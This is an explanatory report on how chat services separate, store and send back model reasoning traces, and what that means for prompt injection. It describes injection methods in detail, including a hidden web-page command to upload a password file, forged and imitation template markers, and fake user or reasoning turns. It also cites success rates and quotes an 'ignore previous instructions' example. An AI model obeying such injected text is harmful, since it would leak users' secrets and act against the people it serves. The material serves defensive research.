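# How deployed chat systems handle model reasoning, and what that does for defences against injected instructions

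## Reasoning text, message roles and injected instructions

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes working text before it gives the user a final answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It may contain a plan, a calculation, a mistake and its correction, or a decision to look something up. Companies that run chat assistants, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mark the trace as separate from the answer, store it differently, and usually show users a summary of it or nothing.

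The reasoning trace also matters for security. Assistants now open web pages, read files and run commands for users, and much of what they read comes from strangers. A stranger can put instructions in a page, hoping an assistant will follow them, which is called prompt injection. Whether the attack works depends a good deal on how well the model distinguishes text from different sources, including its own earlier reasoning.

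### One sequence of tokens

Someone using a chat assistant sees separate messages, but the model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are small units of text such as words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a software library for running language models, explains that every such model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. The operator's instructions, the user's messages, the text that tools return, the model's past answers and its reasoning are all joined end to end in this sequence.

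Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that a model therefore has only its weights and the sequence to work from. If someone deletes an exchange, the model has no record of it, and if someone rewrites one of the model's earlier answers, the model continues from the rewritten version. Developers can do this legitimately. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, notes that a developer may send in assistant messages that the model never generated.

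Software labels each stretch of the sequence with a message role, which marks where the text comes from. OpenAI uses five roles: system for text from OpenAI itself, developer for text from whoever built the application, user for text from the end user, assistant for text the model writes, and tool for text a program returns. The application, not the model, sets these labels. A chat template, which is a set of formatting rules, then turns the list of messages into the single sequence and inserts marker tokens at the boundaries. Hugging Face warns that a chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

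The labels are also supposed to change how the model uses the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the research paper behind their essay, describes how the model is meant to treat each kind of text. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Tool text is outside material that the model should use but never obey. Reasoning text is the model's own, and the model should trust it and act on its conclusions. Some systems give reasoning its own role, while others put it in a channel, which is a further label inside the assistant role.

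An assistant with tools works in a loop. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, such as a command to fetch a page. The application runs the tool, appends whatever the tool returns as a new message with the tool role, and calls the model again on the longer sequence. The model may then reason further or call another tool, until it writes a final answer and ends its turn. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format covers the input format of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. Its example of a complete round, for a question about the weather in San Francisco, puts the standing instructions, the list of functions, the question, one line of reasoning, the tool call and the returned weather data in a single string. The reasoning stays in because the model may need it to continue the job.

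### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection happens when text from a less trusted source gets a model to act as if a more trusted source had given the instruction. In the direct form, the text arrives in the user's own message. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a car dealer has set up an assistant to offer the deals in its catalogue, and a user orders it to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar. Ye and colleagues use a narrower definition that counts only messages that impersonate a more trusted role, for instance by imitating a system prompt or faking a record of the assistant's earlier compliance. Their definition excludes cases where a user simply argues a model into misbehaving.

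In indirect injection, the text arrives through tool output, so the attacker never needs to talk to the assistant. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described this when most people assumed that the user did the prompting. The attacker placed instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and this worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to sum up a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV, which contains a sentence telling the model to call this candidate the best fit. The model receives both the employer's trusted request and the untrusted CV as text.

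The two forms overlap when a user pastes in text they have not read. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user wants to share an article on productivity with colleagues, and the last line of the pasted text contains an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. That line is labelled "user", although the user did not write it. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft a summary, point out the odd request and wait for confirmation.

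OpenAI gives tool output no authority, so the assistant should treat any instruction inside it as information unless someone with authority has said otherwise. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared an updated version of the Model Spec with the previous one. He found that the ranking of authority was fundamentally unchanged and that the update had added manipulation by third parties to the list of main risks.

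### A web page with a hidden instruction

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about a railway station. The assistant can run commands on the user's computer, which has a private file of passwords and access keys. Whoever controls the page has added an instruction to find that file and upload it to an outside server. The instruction is in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display, so visitors see an ordinary article.

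The chat window shows the user's request, perhaps a notice that the assistant is reading the page, and then a short summary. The model receives the following as one continuous text.

| Order | Label | Content | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System and developer | Standing instructions and a list of tools | Nothing |
| 2 | User | The request for a summary | The request |
| 3 | Assistant, reasoning | A note that the page has to be fetched, and with which tool | Nothing, or a shortened account |
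| 4 | Assistant, tool call | The command that fetches the page | Perhaps a notice |
| 5 | Tool | The page's full code, with the article and the hidden instruction | Usually nothing |

The application then calls the model again, and the model writes more reasoning. It may note that the page contains a suspicious command, ignore the command and write the summary. Or it may treat the command as part of the task and write a second tool call that uploads the file. The user could get the same summary in both cases.

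The example follows an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who hid commands of this kind in 100 Wikipedia pages and gave the pages to agents built on OpenAI models. The plain version of the attack had an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal) of 0 to 2% for every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. Those figures come from a fixed set of commands, though, and a determined attacker keeps rewriting the commands until one works. In their essay, the researchers cite tests in which human attackers had a success rate close to 100% against the leading models of late 2025. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both of which have since been replaced by newer models.

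### From step-by-step prompts to encrypted traces

Role labels began as a habit among users. In 2020 a person who typed a sum into OpenAI's GPT-3 might get another sum back, because the model continued the text. Ye and colleagues recount how people learned to write "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" after it, and how ChatGPT in 2022 turned those words into markers that software inserts. Two methods from 2022 for getting models to reason produced the reasoning as part of the answer, without a label of its own. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and large models then did much better at arithmetic and commonsense problems. With eight examples, Google's PaLM set a new best score on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. A few months later,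 in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) got large gains without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained to produce a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before responding. OpenAI hid the trace and showed users a model-written summary. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 models publicly, so anyone who runs them can read the trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training template that puts the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The large commercial providers have kept their traces hidden. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all returned reasoning to developers as an encrypted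 block, which the developer's software sends back with the next request. The provider can then restore the model's earlier reasoning without storing it, and competitors cannot simply collect the traces to train their own models.

### Why reasoning needed a place of its own

People want an answer to be correct, clean and short, but a model does better on a hard problem if it can try an approach, find that it fails and go back. The reasoning it writes along the way is long and untidy, so an interface that showed everything in one stream would make the answer hard to find. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) finds the traces of openly available models long and often confusing, and thinks this is probably a good reason not to normally show them to users.

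Ye and colleagues see the same conflict in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and shifts the model towards whatever scores well. If reasoning and answer form a single output, rewarding short, correct answers also penalises the dead ends the model explored before reaching them, while scoring dead ends leniently allows them in the answer too. If the two parts are labelled, developers can score each by different criteria.

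DeepSeek's training results give this argument some support. DeepSeek-AI trained an early model, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct results and proper use of the tags, not the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as the responses grew longer, but the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces more readable and the model slightly worse at its tasks. When it trained R1 for helpfulness, it judged only the closing summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning. The measured loss was small and concerned only the choice of language, so tidying a trace hurts performance, but perhaps not by much. Comparing a model trained on one undivided stream with a model trained on two would give stronger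 evidence.

A developer can label reasoning separately and still show it to users, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI hid the reasoning partly because it hoped to monitor it for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It held that this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to comply with policy or to please users, and reasoning left untrained in these ways may contain things a company would rather not display. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. DeepSeek trained its model differently too, scoring the whole output for harmlessness, including the reasoning.

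One odd effect of the split is that many models, when a user asks about the reasoning they have just written, deny in the final answer that there was any, even though the trace is still in the sequence and still affects what they write. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because training never rewarded models for quoting the trace. However, DeepSeek's v4 and some Claude models can repeat their reasoning in full.

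Reasoning is useful only if the answer builds on it, so, according to Ye and colleagues, models come to trust whatever they take for their own reasoning. That trust helps the user who wanted a summary of the railway page, as long as the trace records that the page is only material to summarise. It becomes dangerous if the model can mistake a passage in the page for its own reasoning, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. This raises the questions of what separates the trace from a web page in the same sequence, and whether that separation helps stop the upload.

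## How reasoning is marked and separated from the answer

In gpt-oss, a few special tokens separate the model's reasoning from a web page in the same sequence. A special token is a reserved entry in the model's vocabulary that marks a boundary, and ordinary text should not be able to produce it. Companies with closed models don't publish their markers, but OpenAI's Harmony format for gpt-oss is public. DeepSeek's models and Qwen, another Chinese family of open models, use a simpler scheme with a pair of tags.

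### Harmony, message by message

Every Harmony message consists of a start marker, a header, a message marker, the content and an end marker, in that order. The header contains the role and, in the assistant's messages, a channel marker and the name of one of three channels. The `analysis` channel holds the chain of thought, and the `final` channel holds the answer. The `commentary` channel holds most tool calls and occasional notes that tell the user what the model is about to do.

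OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks what 2 + 2 is. The application sends the question, followed by a start marker and the word "assistant". The model then writes the channel marker and "analysis", a remark that this is simple arithmetic, and an end marker. It opens a second message on the final channel, gives the answer and writes a return marker, where the software stops generating. To call a tool, the model ends its message with a call marker instead of a return marker.

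A tool call also needs a recipient, so the header contains "to=" and the tool's name. Calls to developer-defined functions go on the commentary channel. Calls to the browser and Python tools that OpenAI used in training normally go on the analysis channel, though the model sometimes puts them on commentary. Another marker can indicate that the content is JSON, a format for structured data. Ronacher (2026) points out in *Better Models* that the server can use this marker to start restricting the model's output to valid JSON. The tool's result comes back as a message with the tool's name as its role and the assistant as its recipient.

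A parser then sorts the output, reading the tokens as they arrive and tracking the current role, channel and recipient. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, would sort the messages from the railway example as follows.

| What the model writes | Header | Where vLLM sends it |
|---|---|---|
| A note that it has to fetch the page | `analysis` | Reasoning |
| A line telling the user that it will read the page first | `commentary`, no recipient | Visible answer |
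| The command that fetches the page | `commentary`, with a recipient | A separate parser for tool calls |
| The summary | `final` | Visible answer |

### Think tags, and who writes the first one

The DeepSeek and Qwen templates use think tags rather than channels. The reasoning goes between an opening and a closing think tag, and whatever follows the closing tag is the answer. Qwen puts tool calls and tool results in their own tags.

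In Harmony, the model chooses the channel, so it also decides whether to reason. With think tags, the server can make that choice by writing the first tag before the model starts. Ronacher describes how DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek models, does this. To turn reasoning on, it ends the prompt with the opening tag, and the model continues with its reasoning. To turn reasoning off, it ends the prompt with the closing tag, and the model writes the answer as if the reasoning were already over. Ronacher presumes that some commercial services also write the opening marker themselves.

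The amount of reasoning also depends on plain text. To make gpt-oss reason at length, a developer puts the line "Reasoning: high" in the system message. This works because OpenAI trained the model to respond to that line.

A model can still reason when the closing tag is written in advance, but it loses the usual place to do so. Ronacher has seen older models with reasoning switched off put their thoughts into shell commands whose output went nowhere. Anthropic no longer offers the option to switch reasoning off on its strongest models. According to its *Thinking* documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject any request to turn thinking off. Claude Opus 5 still accepts one, except at the two highest effort settings.

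### What the developer receives

Developers who use a hosted service never see the markers. The server strips them out and returns the reasoning in its own field or block, next to the answer.

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which many other companies copy, has no official field for raw reasoning, because OpenAI's hosted models do not return any there. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI therefore asks anyone serving its open models to follow a convention from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenAI extended the specification of its newer Responses interface to cover raw reasoning. Anthropic returns a list of content blocks, each with a type.

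| Interface | Where the reasoning arrives | What the developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions, for gpt-oss | `reasoning` field on the message | The raw trace, unless the request excludes it |
| Responses, for gpt-oss | An item of type `reasoning`, with `reasoning_text` in its `content` and `summary_text` in its `summary` | The raw trace, and a summary if there is one |
| Anthropic Messages | A `thinking` block before the `text` block, with a `signature` field | A summary or an empty field; the signature holds the full trace in encrypted form |
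| Anthropic Messages, reasoning withheld for safety | A `redacted_thinking` block with a `data` field | Nothing |

### When the model breaks the convention

Separating the reasoning from the answer relies on the model putting the right markers in the right places, which it does only because of its training. If the model writes its reasoning on the final channel, the parser passes it to the user as part of the answer. This can be harmful because OpenAI did not train the gpt-oss reasoning to the same safety standard as the answers, and the reasoning may also repeat the developer's private instructions.

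Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes two faults that occasionally appear when a developer turns thinking off. In one, the model writes a tool call into its visible text instead of a proper tool-call block. The turn ends normally, but the call never runs, and the stray text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. Anthropic sees this most often in work that uses tools heavily, such as search. In the other, thinking or other internal tags appear in the answer. A standing instruction not to think makes this worse. A general rule against internal tags works better than one that names the thinking tags. Anthropic's main advice is to leave thinking on and save money with a lower effort setting.

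In *Better Models*, Ronacher reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, searches the model's visible text for leaked tool-call markup and makes the model try again if it finds any. He was investigating a related problem, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 added invented fields to otherwise correct edit commands. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the earlier thinking blocks halved the failure rate. Turning on a strict mode, which presumably stops the model from producing fields outside the tool's definition, eliminated the failures.

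The parser's rules can also hide or expose text. vLLM treats a commentary message as a tool call if it has a recipient and as a note to the user if it has none. So if the model leaves the recipient out of a tool call, the call's raw arguments appear in the visible answer. If the model includes a recipient but the operator has not switched on the tool-call parser, the message appears in neither the reasoning nor the answer. In the Chat Completions interface, vLLM accepts a function name that lacks the expected prefix, which is a common mistake.

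### Keeping outsiders from writing real markers

The markers give a first defence against prompt injection. The text of a marker is public for any open model, so anyone can type it. But the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, can split the typed marker into ordinary tokens like any other text, instead of converting it into the single special token. Willison (2024) shows both outcomes for one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, where the marker for the assistant's turn becomes either one token or six, depending on a setting in Hugging Face's software.

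Suppose the railway assistant runs on an open model. In the hidden part of the page, the attacker types the marker that ends a message, the marker that starts one, the word "user" and the instruction to upload the password file. If the tokenizer converts the markers into special tokens, the model receives a tool message that ends early, followed by a request that can't be distinguished from a real user's by its tokens. If the tokenizer splits the markers into ordinary text, the whole page stays inside the tool message, and the only message boundaries are the ones the application wrote.

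Sanitising can also prevent crashes. *Token Injection* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) reports that a prompt made up only of special tokens can crash the software that runs a model, in both self-hosted and managed services.

Few open models have this defence by default. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models and found that all of them turned typed markers into special tokens. The standard function for applying a chat template did not prevent this in 99.6% of the models, though Willison had hoped it would. With the protective setting switched on, 56.6% of the models still let some marker through, including 84.7% of Qwen's and 72.2% of DeepSeek's, but none from OpenAI, Meta or Google. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has registered as special, and many developers register their tool tags and think tags as ordinary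 additions to the vocabulary, which leaves the markers around tool results and reasoning most exposed to forgery.

Yang and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement. They remove the list of marker names from the part of the software that encodes messages, so no text can produce a marker, and the template code inserts markers by number. None of the 16,415 variations on marker text they tested produced a marker, and average accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed, at 88.9% against 89.1%. Deleting marker text from messages instead damages legitimate content, such as a server log that a user wants the model to inspect. On questions about such content, models scored 2.2% with deletion and 59.9% with the new method. vLLM's *inkling encoding* similarly uses one function for ordinary text and another for special tokens.

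None of this prevents the basic attack, a hidden command with no markers. It also doesn't stop an attacker from writing text that only resembles a boundary or reads like the model's own reasoning.

### ChatInject and imitation markers

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much more often an injection succeeds when it includes a fake boundary. They placed malicious instructions in tool output, first as plain text and then inside the target model's own template markers, labelling an opening demand as a system message and the instruction as a user message. On InjecAgent, which checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned result, the average attack success rate across six open models rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. On AgentDojo, which runs complete tasks with several steps, it rose from 5.18% to 32.05%.

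In a second version, the tool output contained an invented conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agreed on the malicious action, which raised the InjecAgent average to 52.33%. The researchers also tried adding a short expression of agreement inside the model's reasoning markers, as if the model had already decided to comply. They tested this on three models with both collections, and the attack success rate rose in five of the six cases. It rose from 54.8% to 66.1% for Qwen3 on AgentDojo but fell from 51.4% to 48.6% for gpt-oss.

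The attacker doesn't need to know the target's template. Using Qwen's markers raised the attack success rate on InjecAgent from 9.6% to 31.7% for GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models that have since been replaced. The attack still worked better than plain-text injection after a tenth of the characters in the markers were changed at random, so a filter that searches for exact markers would miss some working attacks. But writing the markers in look-alike characters from other alphabets reduced the success rate to about that of plain-text injection.

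Chang and colleagues used hosted models, where each provider's software determined how to encode the markers, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from real special tokens and how much from the text's appearance. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated the two by running open models themselves. They gave each model the same characters twice, once with the markers encoded as special tokens and once as ordinary tokens. For comparison, they tried the injection with role labels in plain words. These are the success rates for harmful actions on InjecAgent.

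| Model | Markers as special tokens | Same text as ordinary tokens | Role labels in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Sanitising removed most of the attack's effect on three of the four models but barely helped Qwen3-8B, apparently because of its reasoning. With reasoning suppressed, the success rate with ordinary tokens dropped from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with special tokens rose slightly. Without a real boundary, the model apparently inferred from the text that a new turn had begun and acted on that inference.

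These figures are for an attacker who doesn't adapt. When Zhan and colleagues tried more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers on each model, the best one came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the attack's success rate with no defence. On three of the models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose internal representation is close to the marker's.

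Yang and colleagues found that sanitising helped much less when the injection was in a text that the model had to classify or answer questions about. A fake user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with real special tokens, 92.8% with ordinary tokens and 93.0% with misspelled markers. The plain instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time. When the system message warned the model to treat the user's text as data, Llama-3.1-8B followed the plain instruction in only 4.1% of cases, but it followed a fake turn in 98.3% of cases with real tokens and 50.0% with ordinary ones. Sanitising therefore helped most when the model already resisted the plain instruction. However, the success rate of fake system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0% after sanitising.

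The newest results, on closed models, are worse for the defender. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tests fake user messages placed in tool output, with markers that the tokenizer treats as ordinary text. Some AgentDojo tasks are so clearly malicious that a model would refuse them from anyone, so the paper first measures how often each model does the task when the real user asks. GPT-5.4 complied 49.8% of the time for the user and 47.8% for the fake message. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 28.6% and 29.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better, at 65.5% and 43.2%. In a second test with harmless tasks, the fake message worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

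These tests favour the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool output, whereas a real application may escape or filter some. Even so, they show that a secure tokenizer isn't enough. The correct rule is to find the last special token and read the role next to it. This is simple, and Edelman and colleagues note that a two-layer network could do it. But in ordinary training data, wording and anything that looks like a marker identify the speaker almost as well, so a model doesn't have to learn the correct rule. In the railway example, the hidden text stays inside the tool message after sanitising, yet the model may still take it for the user's request and upload the file.

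### Who can write into the reasoning channel

Anyone who runs an open model controls the whole sequence and can put any text between the reasoning markers. When a request includes an earlier assistant message with a `reasoning` field, the serving software vLLM copies that field's text into the analysis channel. This is meant to let an application return the model's real reasoning after a tool call, but the conversion code does not check where the text came from.

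A related technique is to write the beginning of the assistant's reply and let the model continue. Developers have used it to fix the format of an answer, and an attacker could use it to supply a decision the model never made. Anthropic now rejects any request that ends with a partly written assistant turn on Claude 4.6 and later models, and on earlier models when thinking is on. The server also uses the `signature` field to confirm that Claude produced a thinking block. If it returned the block without its readable text, it restores the reasoning from the signature and ignores anything the developer has typed into the empty field.

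These restrictions apply to developers, who write the requests. The owner of the railway page can't fill in a `reasoning` field or begin the assistant's turn, unless the application carelessly copies outside text into either place. The page reaches the model only as tool output, so an attacker who wants the model to treat the page's text as reasoning has to rely on role confusion.

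## What is stored and sent back on later turns

The railway assistant can build on its earlier reasoning only if the application sends that reasoning back with the next request or the provider restores it. Providers agree that the model should have this reasoning while it is still working on a reply, but they disagree about what to do with it afterwards. The choice affects security as well as cost, because reasoning about a hostile page can stay in the sequence long after the model first received the page.

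### Why reasoning has to survive a tool call

A tool call pauses the model partway through a reply, and the model continues once the result arrives. Anthropic therefore counts the whole reply as one assistant turn, however many tool calls it contains. Tool results look like user messages in Anthropic's interface, but they don't start a new turn.

Google's *Thought signatures*, a guide to the encrypted reasoning that Gemini models return, gives the example of a user who asks for the status of flight AA100 and, if it is late, a taxi two hours before departure. The model calls the flight tool, finds that the flight is delayed and departs at noon, and books a taxi for 10 a.m. Without its earlier reasoning, the model could still work out this plan from the user's request. In a long debugging job it often couldn't, because the reasoning trace may be the only record of which explanations it has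 ruled out and why it ran a particular command.

Most providers enforce the rule. Anthropic requires the developer to return every thinking block in the turn, unedited and in the original order. This includes blocks that Anthropic has redacted for safety, so code that looks only for the type `thinking` drops the redacted ones without warning. Google checks every step since the last real user message and, for Gemini 3, rejects the request if any step lacks its signature. Requests to Xiaomi's MiMo models also fail if they omit the reasoning behind earlier tool calls, according to the company's notice *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*. SiliconFlow, which hosts open models, sets the same requirement for DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7 in its *interleaved thinking* guide.

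If a developer switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's server accepts the request without an error, but disables thinking for it and removes any thinking from the current turn. The developer can detect this only by checking whether the response contains a thinking block.

### Which models keep reasoning from finished turns

Once the model has given its final answer, OpenAI asks anyone who serves gpt-oss to drop all earlier messages on the analysis channel, though tool calls on the commentary channel can stay. vLLM does this by finding the last final answer in the history and removing every analysis message before it. OpenAI's own Harmony library removes these messages only when the final answer is the last assistant message, so it leaves in old reasoning that a developer sends back in a longer conversation.

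Older Claude models have nearly the same rule with a different trigger. Anthropic strips all previous thinking as soon as the user sends a message that isn't a tool result. So if a user interrupts a job before the model has answered, gpt-oss keeps its reasoning about the unfinished job, but an older Claude model loses it.

Newer hosted models tend to keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. OpenAI changed its approach during 2026. According to the June version of its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, messages carried over from turn to turn but reasoning did not. According to the current version, OpenAI keeps earlier reasoning by default for the GPT-5.6 family, and developers can choose between `current_turn` and `all_turns` for each request. GPT-6.1 Sol also supports both modes. Each response reports which mode applied. `all_turns` has an effect only if the earlier reasoning is available,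 so a developer who sends back only the visible messages gets no benefit from it.

For some Chinese models, whether old reasoning is kept depends on tool use or the operator's choice. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide, the server ignores old reasoning from a turn without tool calls, but developers must return the reasoning from a turn with tool calls in all later turns. The chat template for Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 has a `preserve_thinking` setting, which Fireworks AI, another host of open models, turns on or off according to the mode the developer selects. The turn in progress keeps its think tags in every mode. Fireworks also demonstrates the full-retention mode with GLM-4.7 and reproduces a Z.AI diagram of the alternative, in which the model reasons between tool calls but starts the next turn without its earlier reasoning.

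| Models | Reasoning from finished turns |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Dropped once a final answer follows |
| OpenAI's hosted models before GPT-5.6 | Left out by default |
| GPT-5.6 family | Kept by default |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Stripped at the next user message |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept by default |
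| DeepSeek | Kept for turns with tool calls, ignored for others |
| Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 | Depends on `preserve_thinking` |
| Gemini 3 | Google recommends sending it back but doesn't check |

Google warns that leaving out signatures from earlier turns may make Gemini's answers worse, which suggests that the model uses at least some of the older reasoning.

Changing the rule for old reasoning can make a model perform worse. A model that saw no old reasoning in training may handle it badly, and vLLM's developers say they included their clean-up step because Harmony models expect it. Fireworks advises anyone who trains a model with its reasoning history to serve it in the same mode.

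Stored reasoning also can't always be reused when the application changes models. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within a family, so GPT-5.6 Terra can continue from GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning but not from GPT-5.5's. Anthropic allows reuse between some models and drops the reasoning blocks that the new model can't use, without returning an error or charging for them.

### A two-turn conversation under both rules

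Suppose the user of the railway assistant asks for a summary of the station's page, then asks which trains stop there on Sundays. The assistant fetches the page for the first question and a timetable for the second, so the application makes four requests to the model. The sizes below are invented but plausible.

| Part of the conversation | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool list | 2,000 |
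| Question 1 | 50 |
| Reasoning A, on fetching the page | 200 |
| Call 1 | 50 |
| Page | 6,000 |
| Reasoning B, on what the page contains | 1,000 |
| Summary | 200 |
| Question 2 | 50 |
| Reasoning C, on fetching the timetable | 300 |
| Call 2 | 50 |
| Timetable | 3,000 |

The older Claude models and gpt-oss follow the drop rule, so they stop receiving reasoning A and B when the second question arrives. Under the keep-all rule, a model receives both again on every later request.

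| Request | What the model receives under the drop rule | What it receives under the keep-all rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1, after question 1 | Instructions, question 1 (2,050 tokens) | The same |
| 2, after the page arrives | Instructions, question 1, reasoning A, call 1, page (8,300) | The same |
| 3, after question 2 | Instructions, question 1, call 1, page, summary, question 2 (8,350) | Instructions, question 1, reasoning A, call 1, page, reasoning B, summary, question 2 (9,550) |
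| 4, after the timetable arrives | All of request 3, then reasoning C, call 2, timetable (11,700) | All of request 3, then reasoning C, call 2, timetable (12,900) |

DeepSeek's rule gives the keep-all result here, because the first turn included a tool call.

Keeping all the thinking adds 1,200 tokens to each of the last two requests, which raises the total input from 30,400 to 32,800 tokens. Anthropic bills the retained thinking as input, and the thinking also takes up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once.

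Caching reverses the comparison, so the keep-all rule requires less processing than the drop rule. Providers save their processing of a recent request and reuse it if the next one starts the same way. Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code explains that the match must be exact. Under the keep-all rule, every request starts with the whole of the previous one, so the server processes only what is new. Under the drop rule, request 3 stops matching request 2 right after question 1, where reasoning A used to be. The server can reuse 2,050 tokens but must process the other 6,300, including the entire page. Over the four requests, it processes 17,950 tokens from scratch under the drop rule and 12,900 under the keep-all rule.

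Which rule needs less fresh processing depends on the length of the reasoning. At request 3, the keep-all rule adds reasoning B to the fresh processing, while the drop rule adds call 1 and the page. Keeping everything therefore saves fresh processing as long as reasoning B is shorter than the 6,050 tokens of call 1 and the page combined. OpenAI says its models' reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If reasoning B took 20,000 tokens, the keep-all rule would need 31,900 tokens of fresh processing, and the model would receive the long trace again on every later request.

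Anthropic says keeping the blocks does not make its models perform worse, and it lets developers clear old thinking when they need the space. OpenAI suggests `current_turn` for long jobs whose earlier reasoning the model no longer needs. The old reasoning items can stay in the request, but the server does not pass them to the model.

### Three places to keep the trace

The provider can keep the trace on its own server. The developer then sends only the new message and an identifier for the previous response, and the provider rebuilds the history, including the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *conversation state* guide, the company saves responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to responses in a conversation object, a stored thread that an application can return to later. Server storage saves the developer work, but OpenAI still bills the whole earlier chain as input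 tokens. Google's newer Interactions interface works similarly. By default, the server manages all the reasoning blocks and their signatures, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* guide. API Evangelist (2026) reports that Google holds the conversation for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier, and that developers can turn storage off. It also warns that an application that relies on state it doesn't hold becomes tied to the service as well as to the model.

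In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*, Goedecke argues that OpenAI is keen on server-side storage because it keeps its models' reasoning secret. He says an ordinary list of messages works just as well for caching and for calling several tools, but can't carry a reasoning trace that the developer isn't allowed to see. Without the trace, OpenAI's models would seem weaker in other companies' software than in ChatGPT. This explains why OpenAI wanted a new interface better than it explains why the interface had to store anything, because, as Goedecke notes, OpenAI can also give the developer the trace in encrypted form. In June 2026 developers still had to request the encrypted trace, but OpenAI now includes it by default whenever it isn't storing the response.

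With open models, the developer usually holds the reasoning trace in plain text and can read it, search it for passwords, shorten it, delete it or rewrite it. A server can check that the reasoning field isn't empty, as Xiaomi's does, but the text alone doesn't show whether the model wrote it.

Encrypting the reasoning trace lets the provider control it without storing it. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's account of a weekend spent testing these blocks, explains that providers need this because some customers forbid them to retain any data and some applications manage their own history. In both cases, the application has to store the transcript, including the reasoning, and send it back on later turns. The disadvantage is that developers cannot read part of their own conversation history.

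### Inside an encrypted reasoning block

No provider had published a detailed description of its encryption by July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, so most of what outsiders know about the blocks is inference. They describe the block as an envelope for authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard technique that hides a text and also protects it against changes. The envelope has four parts:

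- The header is readable and, depending on the provider, can contain the model's name, the type of block, a version number and the identity of the key.
- The nonce is a value that should never repeat under the same key. It makes identical traces look different once encrypted.
- The ciphertext is the encrypted trace.
- The authentication tag is a short code computed with the secret key, which allows the server to detect changes.

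If K is the provider's secret key, N the nonce, H the header and P the trace, encryption produces the ciphertext C and the tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, H, P)

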